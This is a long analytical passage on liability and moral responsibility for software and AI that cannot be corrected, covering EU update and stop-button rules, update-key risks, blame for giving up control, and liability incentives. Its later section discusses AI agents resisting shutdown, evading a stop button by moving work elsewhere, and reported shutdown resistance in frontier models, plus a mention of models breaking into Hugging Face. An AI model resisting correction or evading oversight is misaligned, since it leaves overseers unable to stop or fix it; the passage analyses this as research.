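Under Annex I, a manufacturer must ensure that "vulnerabilities can be addressed through security updates". Where appropriate, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. The manufacturer must keep fixing weaknesses throughout a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected life if that is shorter. A product that people will use for much longer, such as a heating controller, may need a longer period. Buyers must be able to see the period's end date when they buy the product.

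The duties begin in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This includes products they sold before the law applied.
- From 11 December 2027, new products must meet the other requirements, including the one on updates. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

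The maker of a device with no update channel may therefore already have to report an attack even though it can't fix the device remotely. Units of the same device that it first puts on the EU market in 2028 will have to meet the update requirement. The requirement depends on an assessment of the product's risks, so the maker of a very simple device might be able to justify leaving updates out. Otherwise, it can't lawfully sell the device without them. Authorities can order a withdrawal or recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Missing updates can also lead to compensation claims under the Product Liability Directive.

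The Act also limits when a manufacturer can give up control. If it destroyed its signing keys in the second year of a five-year support period, it could no longer provide the updates it owed. Once the period ends, it may stop providing them, although the recitals suggest that it consider giving the source code to another company or to the public so that somebody else can make repairs. A manufacturer that goes out of business before the period ends has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but no law can make it send updates after it has closed.

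If an immutable smart contract counts as a product under the Act, a company that sold access to it might have serious trouble complying, because it could only publish a separate, corrected contract. The maker of a commercial open-weight model can comply more easily because it can release corrected weights. The Act requires manufacturers to offer updates, but users can decline them.

The Act places no duties on volunteers who contribute code to open-source projects that they are not responsible for. It also places none on anyone who publishes open-source software without making money from it, even if they release new versions regularly. Making money includes charging for the software, supplying it to sell other services, and accepting donations that exceed its costs in order to make a profit.

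"Open-source software stewards" fall between volunteers and manufacturers. They are organisations that give sustained support to free software that businesses use. A foundation that maintains an encryption library might be one. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some problems, but they don't owe users five years of updates and can't be fined. If a company builds the library into a doorbell, it has to deal with the library's weaknesses. The duty to provide updates therefore falls on whoever supplies the product commercially, who may not be the person best able to correct the code.

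### A stop button for high-risk AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Among other things, those people must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters because cutting power to a machine holding something heavy, for example, could be worse than letting it finish.

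High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or help to run critical infrastructure. The provider must build in the means of oversight, including the stop button, and the organisation using the system must assign competent people to use them. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

An AI system can therefore comply with Article 14 even if its creator has lost all control over it. For example, if a firm builds a recruitment tool on an open-weight model and gives each employer a button that stops the tool and returns applications to a human, the employer can intervene even though the model's developer can't. A loan-approval agent that ran on sealed hardware and ignored everyone's commands would be unlawful, even if it were released as open source, because the AI Act's exemption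 for open-source software doesn't extend to high-risk systems. But an agent that traded cryptocurrency on its own account might not be high-risk, in which case Article 14 wouldn't prevent someone from making it unstoppable.

A stop button does not provide effective oversight if the system can get around it, for example by moving its work to another machine when someone presses the button. Article 14 therefore requires part of what AI researchers mean by corrigibility. It covers interruption but does not require a system to accept retraining.

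The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Digital Policy Alert records that on 29 June the Council adopted a law changing the timetable. The duty now begins on 2 December 2027 for systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* and the European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts its position on AI Omnibus* show that the Council and Parliament had both asked for these dates. Once the duty applies, a provider that sells a system without adequate oversight risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and authorities can take the system off the market.

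### The danger of keeping a key

An attacker who gains control of the system used to correct software may use it to distribute malicious code. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds hid malicious code in one of its updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update because it came from SolarWinds with a genuine signature. An attacker who finds a flaw in a device usually still has to reach each device, but one who controls the update system can deliver the attack through the manufacturer's own updates.

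The maker itself may misuse the power to change a product's software. In 2016, software that HP had installed on some of its printers began rejecting other companies' ink cartridges. The owners had not agreed to give up cheaper ink, and they could reasonably have wished that HP could not change printers they had already bought.

A court can also control a key by ordering its holder to use it. In February 2023, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis, a cryptocurrency service, to help recover assets from a large theft in 2022. Oasis could do so because it had administrative access to contracts that the thief was using. Most people would welcome that result, but a government that wanted to seize a dissident's savings could give the same kind of order, and it would work the same way. Someone like Tyler Almeida, the Tornado Cash user who donated to Ukraine, has good reason to prefer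 pools that nobody can be forced to alter.

These risks depend on what the key can do. Someone who steals a key that only pauses a contract can lock people out of their money, which is bad, but can't take it. A stolen upgrade key may let the thief rewrite the contract and empty it. Developers can reduce this danger by separating the two powers:

1. A small group can pause the contract immediately if it discovers an attack.
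2. Anyone who wants to upgrade the contract has to publish the new code and wait, perhaps for seven days, before it takes effect.
3. During the wait, users can inspect the new code and withdraw their money if they don't trust it.
4. The pause ends automatically after a fixed time, so the group can't freeze the contract forever.

The third step has a problem. If the pause also blocks withdrawals, users can't leave before a bad upgrade takes effect, but if it doesn't, a thief who has found a flaw in the withdrawal function can keep stealing. The developers could keep withdrawals closed during the emergency and reopen them for several days before the upgrade, but only if they can first make withdrawals safe without the upgrade. No arrangement can both repair the software instantly and fully protect users from the people making the repair.

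The four laws create this danger to different degrees. Article 14 of the AI Act adds little, because each organisation can have its own stop button and someone who steals one gains no power over the others. Under the Data Act, the parties to an agreement can share the power to stop it. The state DAO laws require a real power to upgrade, though a DAO can probably delay upgrades or divide that power among many people. The Cyber Resilience Act carries the largest risk because a single manufacturer may be able to send automatic updates to millions of devices. That risk is easier to justify for a doorbell, whose owner is unlikely to find or fix its security flaws, than for a service whose users chose it because they didn't want to trust anyone with a key.

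## Whether giving up control removes blame

Developers may destroy the key for modifying their software where no law requires them to keep it, and they sometimes have good reasons to. Court rulings don't settle whether it is then fair to blame them for what the software does, because that is a moral question. The argument from lost control is that blaming them is unfair because people are responsible only for what they control.

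### Two conditions for blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for an action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. The person must have acted with enough freedom or control (the control condition) and must have been suitably aware of what they were doing and what might follow (the epistemic condition).

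Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) point out in *The Truth about Tracing* that each condition has a familiar excuse. A kleptomaniac with a literally irresistible urge to steal can say "I couldn't help it". A guest who spoils a surprise party because nobody told them it was a surprise can say that they didn't know and had no reason to know.

Philosophers disagree about what control involves. Some think the person must have been able to act differently. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require "guidance control", which has two parts. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes them as follows. The process leading to the action must be able to recognise strong reasons and respond to them in a wide enough range of circumstances, and it must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. Someone whose phobia stops them from going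 outside to help an injured neighbour lacks guidance control. A developer who weighs up the risks and then destroys a key controls that action under either definition.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias makes the best-known argument that nobody may be to blame for what a machine does in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from how people usually divide responsibility for a product. If someone burns their house down while using a candle normally, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner had no reason to expect an explosion and so had less control.

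Blame is harder to divide between maker and operator when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, that the code was correct, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gained on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the vehicle's choice to deserve blame. He calls such cases the responsibility gap, and he expects them to become more common because he thinks society can't do without learning machines.

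This argument is mainly about unpredictability, which is different from being unmodifiable. The Tornado Cash pools are unmodifiable but do what their code specifies, and Matthias accepts that programmers are responsible for conventional programs like that. If a chatbot kept learning on its maker's servers, the maker could switch it off at any moment but might not be able to predict its next answer. A published AI model falls between these two cases. Nobody can work out its behaviour by reading its weights, but the weights stay the same unless somebody alters them, so the developer can test the same model that people will later run.

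Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for *selling* a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers. He treats this as a separate issue and adds that there might have been no safer system to sell. This issue is central for unmodifiable software, because the developer could often have kept a key, added a pause function or waited.

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either the harm is blameless or somebody, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, deserves indirect blame for it. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) say that the real problem is "control gaps", in which an agent has less control than it morally ought to have. They propose a second-order "duty of moral control". If developers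 have such a duty, a lack of control can't automatically excuse them, because it may itself be what they did wrong.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a mirage. It argues that because an AI system can't bear any responsibility, all of it falls on the people who design, deploy and operate the system. But even if a machine can't be at fault, it doesn't follow that a person was. The Mars vehicle's accident may have been bad luck, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view allows.

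### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Fischer and Tognazzini describe a man named Dan who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are so poor that he can't help it. Dan is still responsible, because he had control over whether to get drunk and should have known what it might lead to. Philosophers call this "tracing". It works only if Dan met both conditions when he chose to drink, so a driver impaired by an unknown side effect of a new medicine would not be to blame.

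Suppose a developer destroys the upgrade key to a savings contract in 2027, and a thief exploits a fault in the contract in 2029. She couldn't stop the theft by then, but she had freely chosen to destroy the key.

If she published the contract without testing its code properly, she is to blame for that. Someone who posts a parcel bomb is likewise to blame for posting it, even though they have no control over it when it explodes. Tracing is needed only to blame her for later failing to repair the contract. She could not repair it by then, so the blame has to come from her earlier decision to make repairs impossible.

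Tracing also doesn't show that the earlier decision was wrong. If Dan had given his car keys to a friend before he started drinking, getting drunk would have been harmless. A developer who destroys an upgrade key needs to justify that decision, and sometimes she can.

Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary or mistaken. Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, reports Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible. Tiffany, in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, objects to transferring guilt from an earlier act to a later one, in morality as well as criminal law. According to Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, Andrew Khoury holds that people deserve blame for their actions but not for the consequences. On Khoury's view, Dan would be just as blameworthy if the road had been empty.

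King's and Khoury's views don't help the developer much, because under both, people can still blame her for what she did in 2027. However, Khoury's view is relevant to the question Pertsev's lawyer raised about how long responsibility lasts. If blame depends only on what developers did and their attitude when they did it, a developer who carelessly locked a faulty contract is no more to blame after the tenth theft than after the first, unless she has since done something else wrong.

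### Was the harm foreseeable?

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many apparent cases of tracing fail the epistemic condition. His main example is Jeff, a rude middle manager who lays off his employees cruelly. Vargas supposes that Jeff's rudeness is now so ingrained that he can't help it. Jeff deliberately became rude at 15, after noticing that rude boys seemed to have more success with girls. But no 15-year-old could reasonably foresee that this would affect how he dismissed people decades later. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise the epistemic condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

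Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff only needed to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, not that there would be layoffs. They add that he didn't need to be certain. In another of Vargas's examples, a man who has been drinking throws his young niece into the air and fails to catch her. He should have known he might drop her, even though he couldn't have been certain of it.

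On this view, the founders of Tornado Cash can be blamed because they could foresee thieves using a mixer when they locked the pools in 2020, even if they didn't foresee any particular hack. Pertsev's judges thought this use was predictable from the start.

But if we describe the danger too broadly, almost every harm becomes foreseeable, since every programmer knows that software sometimes harms people. A reasonable test is whether the developer could foresee the danger in enough detail to have a reason to act differently. The maker of the smoke alarm that froze when used with a new router couldn't have predicted that router, but could have predicted that new routers would appear during the alarm's ten-year life. That was a reason to include updates or put the smoke sensor on a separate chip. If the alarm had instead failed because of a physical effect that no scientist had yet discovered,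 the maker would have a good excuse.

Shabo thinks Fischer and Tognazzini's reply depends too heavily on Jeff having *decided* to become a jerk. People can also develop serious moral failings gradually, without any moment when the danger should have been obvious. He suggests that philosophers might drop the foreseeability requirement for such cases while keeping it for drunk driving. Software can develop similarly, as when a hobby project slowly attracts millions of dollars of other people's money.

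Destroying the key needed to modify an AI system is usually a deliberate choice, like deciding to drink, rather than a gradual change, like slowly becoming a worse person. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2011), Timpe notes that tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice is much less problematic when that choice was deliberate, as when a student goes to a party instead of studying and then fails a test. Vargas's objection to tracing therefore defends developers who drifted into losing control better than it defends those who planned it.

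### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into requirements for designing autonomous machines, especially weapons. They say that a system is under "meaningful human control" only if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A program that tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the photograph fails a basic version of this test, because it will get the answer wrong when a husky stands in snow.
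- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be able to intervene at the last moment. The paper expressly allows control from a distance in space and time, so unmodifiable software could in principle meet both conditions. For instance, a savings contract could automatically stop withdrawals if an unusual amount of money left within an hour. But a locked program can respond only to reasons its developers anticipated, and nobody can update it later to handle a danger they missed.

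Whether the Tornado Cash pools meet the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. The pools serve the founders' aim of privacy very well, but they treat a thief's password the same as a donor's, so they don't respond to theft victims' reasons for wanting their money back. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that which reasons are relevant is a moral question that their definition can't settle.

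In discussing tracing, they describe programmers who understand a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Since no single person has both kinds of understanding, they say there is arguably a responsibility gap. Awkwardly, this might seem to let a developer create a gap just by believing that self-running code isn't her responsibility. But the programmers at least assumed that commanders would make the moral decisions. A developer who locks a contract that nobody will operate has no commander to rely on, and she can certainly understand that people may blame her.

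### Four developers

Suppose four developers each write a smart contract to hold strangers' savings. All the contracts contain the same coding error, and a thief uses it to steal the deposits.

- Anna paid outside experts to check her code and ran the contract for a year with small deposits. She then destroyed the upgrade key, because anyone who had it, including her, could have taken the money. She told her users that nobody could make repairs.
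- Ben destroyed his key so that victims would have nobody to pursue.
- Carla copied a setup script that gave up ownership automatically, and never thought about what that meant.
- David kept his key. A researcher told him about the error in 2028, but he did nothing.

| Developer | Blame for the release | Blame for failing to repair | Duty to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Little or none | None | Arguable |
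| Ben | Yes, for trying to leave victims without a remedy | Yes, through destroying the key, unless users' safety also justified it | Strong |
| Carla | Yes, for carelessness | Only through that carelessness | Strong |
| David | Depends on how well he tested the code | Yes, directly | Strong |

Ben's case is difficult if he took the same precautions as Anna, because his users were then as safe as hers and only his motive was different. He deserves more blame than Anna if blame depends on a person's attitude towards others, as Khoury thinks, but not if it depends only on the risk he imposed. But someone who wants to escape claims has less reason to pay for careful testing, so their conduct will probably differ too. Ben also can't easily say that the harm surprised him, because he destroyed the key expecting that somebody might have a claim. The same would be true of Ooki DAO's founders if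 they gave up control for the reason that regulators alleged.

Whether Carla is to blame depends on when ignorance is an excuse. On one strict view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her ignorance excuses her unless she is to blame for it, and she is to blame for it only if she knowingly did something wrong earlier, such as skipping instructions she knew she ought to read. Critics object that people could then avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that the strict view relies on too narrow an idea of control, and offers an alternative based on people's capacities. Carla was capable of finding out what the script did, and she was asking strangers to trust her with their savings, so it is fair to blame her. A student who posted a practice contract that strangers unexpectedly filled with money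 would have a much better excuse.

David is the easiest to judge. In 2028 he knew about the fault and could have fixed it, so he met both conditions at once, and we can blame him without tracing his responsibility back to an earlier decision. If the researcher had told Anna about the error instead, she could not have repaired it, but she could have warned her users to withdraw their money. She would have been directly to blame if she had not warned them.

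### Owing compensation without deserving blame

A driver who swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked car has done nothing wrong, but may still owe the car's owner for the damage. Anna could be in a similar position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. So a person can have too little control to be blamed but enough to owe compensation.

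Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society holds no one responsible and shares the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance. That seems fair for a lost Mars vehicle, but Anna chose to run a risk with other people's money. If she earned fees from the contract, she could reasonably be expected to set some aside for losses or buy insurance. The main argument in her favor is that her users knew the contract was locked and may have chosen it for that reason. That argument would not apply to a stranger injured by an unstoppable AI agent, because the stranger never agreed to the risk. Giving the software away would remove the argument based on fees, but it would not excuse carelessness, as Choi argues about open AI models.

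Other philosophers look for a kind of responsibility between blame and payment. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions Goetze's proposal that people can be vicariously responsible for machines through "moral entanglement" with them. Kiener (2022) asks whether people could close a responsibility gap simply by choosing to take responsibility. Anna might do this by promising in advance to investigate any loss and explain it to her users, even if she isn't at fault.

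None of this helps if the developer is no longer there. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses AI agents that outlive their owners, and suggests finding ways to hold the agent itself, or some entity connected with it, accountable. People can still blame a dead developer, but a victim can collect money only if the developer left some behind. The problem is therefore who can pay, and a compensation fund could solve it without anyone deciding whether a machine can be guilty.

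### What remains of the argument

Dan's case shows that people can be responsible for harm they couldn't control when it happened. Still, Anna is not to blame in 2029 for failing to make a repair that had become impossible, provided she had good reason to make it impossible. She also has an excuse for dangers that nobody could have foreseen when she gave up the key. David's excuse is weaker, because he could still act on anything he learned after 2027. Morally, as under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a creator who keeps control has to keep up with new knowledge. Giving up the key can end that responsibility, but it doesn't excuse the choices the creator made before then.

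## Whether liability rules discourage systems that can be corrected

A developer that keeps the power to correct its software may be liable for dangers that appear years later. If giving up that power also ends that liability, the law gives developers a financial incentive to release software they can't repair. The size of the incentive depends on the liability rule, as an example with invented figures shows.

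### What an update channel costs its owner

A company is about to release a program. There is a 10% chance that someone will discover a serious fault after release. The fault would do $100 million of harm if the company couldn't patch it, but only $20 million if it could, since a patch would reach most users in time. Keeping an update channel would cost $3 million.

With the channel, the expected cost to society is $3 million plus 10% of $20 million, which makes $5 million. Without it, the expected cost is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. Society is therefore better off if the company keeps the channel. But the company will probably consider only the costs it has to pay itself:

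| Liability rule | Company's cost with the channel | Company's cost without it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability: it pays for all the harm | $5 million | $10 million | Keeps the channel |
| Control-based liability: it pays for late faults only if it kept control | $5 million | Nothing | Drops the channel |
| No liability | $3 million | Nothing | Drops the channel |
| Negligence: it pays only for lack of care, and leaving out the channel counts as lack of care | $3 million | $10 million | Keeps the channel |

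Under the negligence rule, a company that patches promptly has taken reasonable care, so the victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm.

Updates can also earn money by letting a company sell new features and keep its subscribers. The company keeps the channel only if this commercial value exceeds $5 million under control-based liability, or $3 million with no liability. A company whose updates are worth $4 million would therefore keep the channel if it could never be sued, but drop it under control-based liability.

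Control-based liability does have one advantage over no liability. A company that keeps the update channel for commercial reasons will want to use it for safety too, because a patch cuts its liability from $100 million to $20 million. Without liability, it might send out new features and leave the fault unfixed.

Real laws mix these rules. Article 11(2) of the EU's Product Liability Directive resembles control-based liability, but a maker without an update channel still has to pay for most faults that were in its code from the start. If such faults accounted for 80% of the expected harm, the company in the example would pay $8 million without the channel and $5 million with it, so it would keep the channel even if updates earned it nothing. At 50%, it would pay the same either way. The incentive to give up control is therefore strongest for makers who worry more about new kinds of attack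 than about their own mistakes. Laws that require updates can remove the choice.

Sometimes dropping the channel is the right decision. Suppose thieves might hijack it, adding $6 million of expected harm. Keeping the channel would then cost society $11 million, compared with $10 million for dropping it. Under full liability, the company would make the right choice in both versions of the example because its costs match society's, whereas under control-based liability it would drop the channel in both.

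### Why Congress protected websites that moderate

American courts created a similar incentive for online services in the 1990s. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), a company sued CompuServe for carrying a newsletter that had allegedly defamed the company. CompuServe had no opportunity to read each issue before subscribers could. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York treated CompuServe like a newsstand, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knows or has reason to know the publication's contents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024).

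Prodigy, a rival of CompuServe, tried to keep its message boards suitable for families. It used software to screen messages for offensive language and appointed "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. When an anonymous user accused the investment bank Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the bank sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, and so liable for what its users wrote. Prodigy objected that it couldn't read 60,000 messages a day. Ain replied that its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to greater liability than CompuServe.

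Ain considered the worry that his ruling would make other services give up control of their boards. He rejected it because he thought the market would pay a service for its extra control and the liability that came with it. In the example, this means that control would be worth more than $5 million in business. He may have been right about a service that advertised itself to families, but other services might have found moderation worth doing only if it didn't expose them to lawsuits.

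Chris Cox, then a member of Congress, read about the ruling in a newspaper and began drafting a bill to reverse it. In *The PACT Act and Section 230*, Cox (2020) told a Senate committee that the ruling had created a "perverse incentive" to avoid even modest moderation. His bill, written with Ron Wyden, became Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*). It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post, and separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. One of its stated aims is "to remove disincentives" for developing and using blocking and filtering technology.

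Cox's account of the incentive is convincing, but it was a prediction. Congress passed the law less than nine months after Ain's ruling, which left little time to see whether services would stop moderating.

Courts then read the protection broadly. In 1997 a federal appeals court considered the case of Kenneth Zeran, who received threatening calls after someone posted his phone number in a fake advertisement for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing. He complained to America Online, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one replaced it. The court held that Section 230 protected the company even though Zeran had notified it. For most claims about users' posts, the law had moved from something like control-based liability to something like no liability. Services could now moderate without increasing their liability, but they had little legal reason to do so. Thirty years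 later, a California State Assembly committee document criticizes the law for absolving large technology companies of responsibility for "their own design decisions".

The comparison with software faults is imperfect because Prodigy faced liability for a user's post, whereas a developer usually wrote the faulty code itself and so has a weaker claim to immunity.

The cases also treat unused control differently from the EU Directive. In *Stratton Oakmont*, Ain approved of an earlier decision, *Auvil v. CBS*, in which apple growers sued local television stations for broadcasting a critical report. The stations had a contractual right to stop the broadcast, and the equipment and three hours in which to do it, but the court did not hold them liable, because they had not exercised editorial control over it. Under that approach, a service could keep the ability to delete posts without becoming liable,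 as long as it didn't use it. Under the Directive, even an unused ability to send updates counts as control. The Directive may therefore discourage makers from keeping any control over their systems, whereas *Stratton Oakmont* discouraged services from using the control they had.

### Evidence from smart contracts and AI companies

Smart contracts are a good place to look for this effect because blockchains keep a public record of them. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) examined more than 44 million Ethereum contracts and found that only 3% were upgradeable. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 51 million contracts created up to September 2022 and found that 14.2% were proxies. Of those proxies, 32.2% allowed upgrades, which implies that about 4.6% of all the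 contracts were upgradeable.

These low figures don't show that developers are avoiding liability. Code on Ethereum can't be changed unless the developer does extra work, so someone who has never thought about lawsuits will normally release an unmodifiable contract. Many contracts are also barely used. About 90% of those whose activity Qasse and colleagues analysed had recorded only one transaction, usually their own creation. The figures give an abandoned experiment the same weight as an exchange holding millions of dollars, so they are weak evidence about the choices that matter most.

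Qasse and colleagues found that only 0.34% of upgradeable contracts had ever been upgraded, and suggested that developers might find upgrades complicated or prefer to keep a contract stable. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades*, found upgrades in 583 of 57,118 proxies, or about 1%. Developers most often made upgrades to add functions or change existing ones. This suggests that commercial value is a reason to keep an update channel, as in the example.

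Security can also affect when developers give up control. Wang and colleagues note that attackers tend to find flaws in immutable contracts soon after release, whereas flaws connected with upgrades typically emerge in mature contracts that hold a lot of money. A developer might therefore keep the upgrade key for the first few months, when mistakes in the original code are most likely to surface, and then destroy it. Someone looking only at the blockchain couldn't tell whether the developer destroyed the key for security or on a lawyer's advice.

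A better test would compare how often developers gave up control before and after a change in the law. Researchers could check whether developers of privacy tools made more contracts immutable after the *Van Loon* ruling that the Treasury could not sanction such contracts, while game developers, who had little reason to fear sanctions, did not. The counts by Qasse, Ebrahimi and Liu and their colleagues do not include that comparison.

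A few developers, including Roman Storm and the founders of what became Ooki DAO, have reportedly talked about the legal advantages of giving up control. In Bloomberg Law, the lawyers Daniel Davis and Alexander Kim advised developers to think about upgradeability early. They warned that the decision can have lasting legal consequences, partly because nobody can add a proxy to a contract already released without one. Their advice shows that lawyers recognize the incentive, but not how many developers have acted on it.

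AI companies' choices are just as hard to interpret. A company that hosts its model can charge for each use, and that revenue may far exceed the liability that comes with control, so its decision to host doesn't show that it is unworried about lawsuits. Companies that support publishing weights have given reasons other than liability, such as competition. Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but planned to publish the weights of the next version. It made both decisions under much the same liability law, so something else probably explains the difference.

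Neither the contract counts nor the companies' public reasons show that liability is driving developers to give up control on a large scale. The argument for such an effect rests mainly on developers' incentives. Ooki DAO is the clearest example, if the regulator's account is right.

### Does liability affect whether an AI accepts correction?

An update channel is of little use if an AI system resists the update. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of a corrigible system and argued that rational agents have a default incentive to resist correction. An agent whose goal is to finish a task will usually fail if someone switches it off or gives it another goal, so it has a reason to prevent both.

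Adding a shutdown button doesn't remove an agent's reason to resist correction. If the designers reward the agent too little for shutting down, it will have an incentive to stop people from pressing the button, and if they reward it too much, it will have an incentive to get the button pressed. The agent must also build the same shutdown behaviour into any new systems it creates, or they could keep running after it stops. Soares and colleagues examined several mathematical proposals and found none that met all their requirements.

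Researchers have since tried other approaches. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes three of them:

- **Uncertainty:** the agent is unsure what its goal should be and treats a human's attempt to stop it as evidence that it is doing the wrong thing. This can fail if the agent is overconfident or has mistaken beliefs about how rational people are.
- **Indifference to duration:** the agent has no preference between being shut down early and running for longer, so it has no reason to interfere with the button.
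- **Training:** developers reward the agent for deferring to people and penalise it for avoiding shutdown.

The paper still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. The problem also arises in practice. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish whose title reports that incomplete tasks "induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs".

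Control-based liability depends on whether the developer can patch a system, not on whether the system is corrigible (disposed to accept correction). Destroying the update channel doesn't make an AI less corrigible, since training has usually fixed that disposition before release. But liability can affect how much a developer spends on that training.

Suppose the program in the example is an AI agent that accepts corrections only half the time. When it resists, the fault does the same $100 million of harm as it would without a patch. The expected harm with the channel rises from $2 million to $6 million. Under full liability, the company would be willing to spend up to $4 million to make the agent accept every correction. With no liability, it would have no legal reason to spend anything. Under control-based liability, keeping the channel would now cost $9 million instead of $5 million, so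 the company would have even more reason to drop it. After dropping it, the company would gain nothing from making the agent accept corrections.

If an agent hid from its operator's shutdown command and then hurt someone, the victim could also argue that the agent's tendency to resist shutdown was a design defect. That argument would work just as well against a developer that had given up all control, because the agent already had this tendency when the developer released it. A negligence claim would be harder to win, because failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved is not in itself careless. The victim would have to show that the developer skipped known precautions or should not have released the agent at all.

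Lawmakers who wanted to reward corrigibility would have to specify whose corrections count. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody, including criminals. If a hospital's agent stopped whenever a visitor told it to, it would be easy to shut down but dangerous. With an open-weight model, the developer, the business running it and the user may all claim legitimate authority.

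How a system should respond to correction can also depend on the circumstances. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops an earlier requirement that agents never try to cause their own shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. A law requiring every system to be neutral about shutdown would prohibit that behaviour.

### Ways to remove the incentive

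The simplest remedy is to make developers liable for faults that appear later, whether or not they kept control of the system. A developer would then gain no legal advantage by destroying the key needed to modify it, but could still do so if the key was more dangerous than useful.

This remedy fails when the developer can't pay the full damages. If the company in the example had only $40 million, it could lose no more than that, so its expected liability without the channel would be $4 million instead of $10 million. Keeping the channel would still cost $5 million, so the company would drop it. Any company with less than $50 million would do the same, unless its updates were valuable enough to make up the difference. Many small blockchain projects and volunteer developers have far less than $50 million.

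The law could also protect developers who patch promptly. American evidence law already bars plaintiffs from using some patches to prove that a product was defective. A legislature could go further and excuse a developer from paying for harm that occurred before a prompt patch reached users, much as Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable posts.

On its own, this protection would be a weak incentive to keep the channel. Under control-based liability, it would reduce the cost of keeping the channel from $5 million to $3 million, but dropping the channel would still cost nothing. The protection would work much better if developers without a channel were fully liable, because keeping the channel would then cost the company $3 million and dropping it $10 million. Its main disadvantage is that people hurt before the patch arrived would get nothing from the developer. Zeran's case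 suggests that courts might also extend the protection well beyond the conduct lawmakers meant to encourage.

Compulsory insurance would help when developers can't pay damages. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. If insurers priced the risk in the example accurately and charged nothing for their own costs, the company would pay a $2 million premium with the channel and $10 million without it. It would then keep the channel even if it had little money of its own.

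But insurers may not know enough to set the right price. If they charged everyone $6 million, the company would pay $9 million with the channel and $6 million without it, so compulsory insurance would encourage it to give up control. Some AI disasters could also be too large to insure. For those, Weil and colleagues would expand punitive damages, which make a defendant pay more than the victim lost. A company could then have to pay heavily, while it still had money, for a smaller accident that might have become a catastrophe, but this works only if such an accident happens before the catastrophe.

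The last remedy is to hold whoever runs the system liable. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post written after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, proposes treating an AI's actions as those of the company or person that deployed it. A business that ran an open-weight model would be liable for what the model did, even if someone else had built it.

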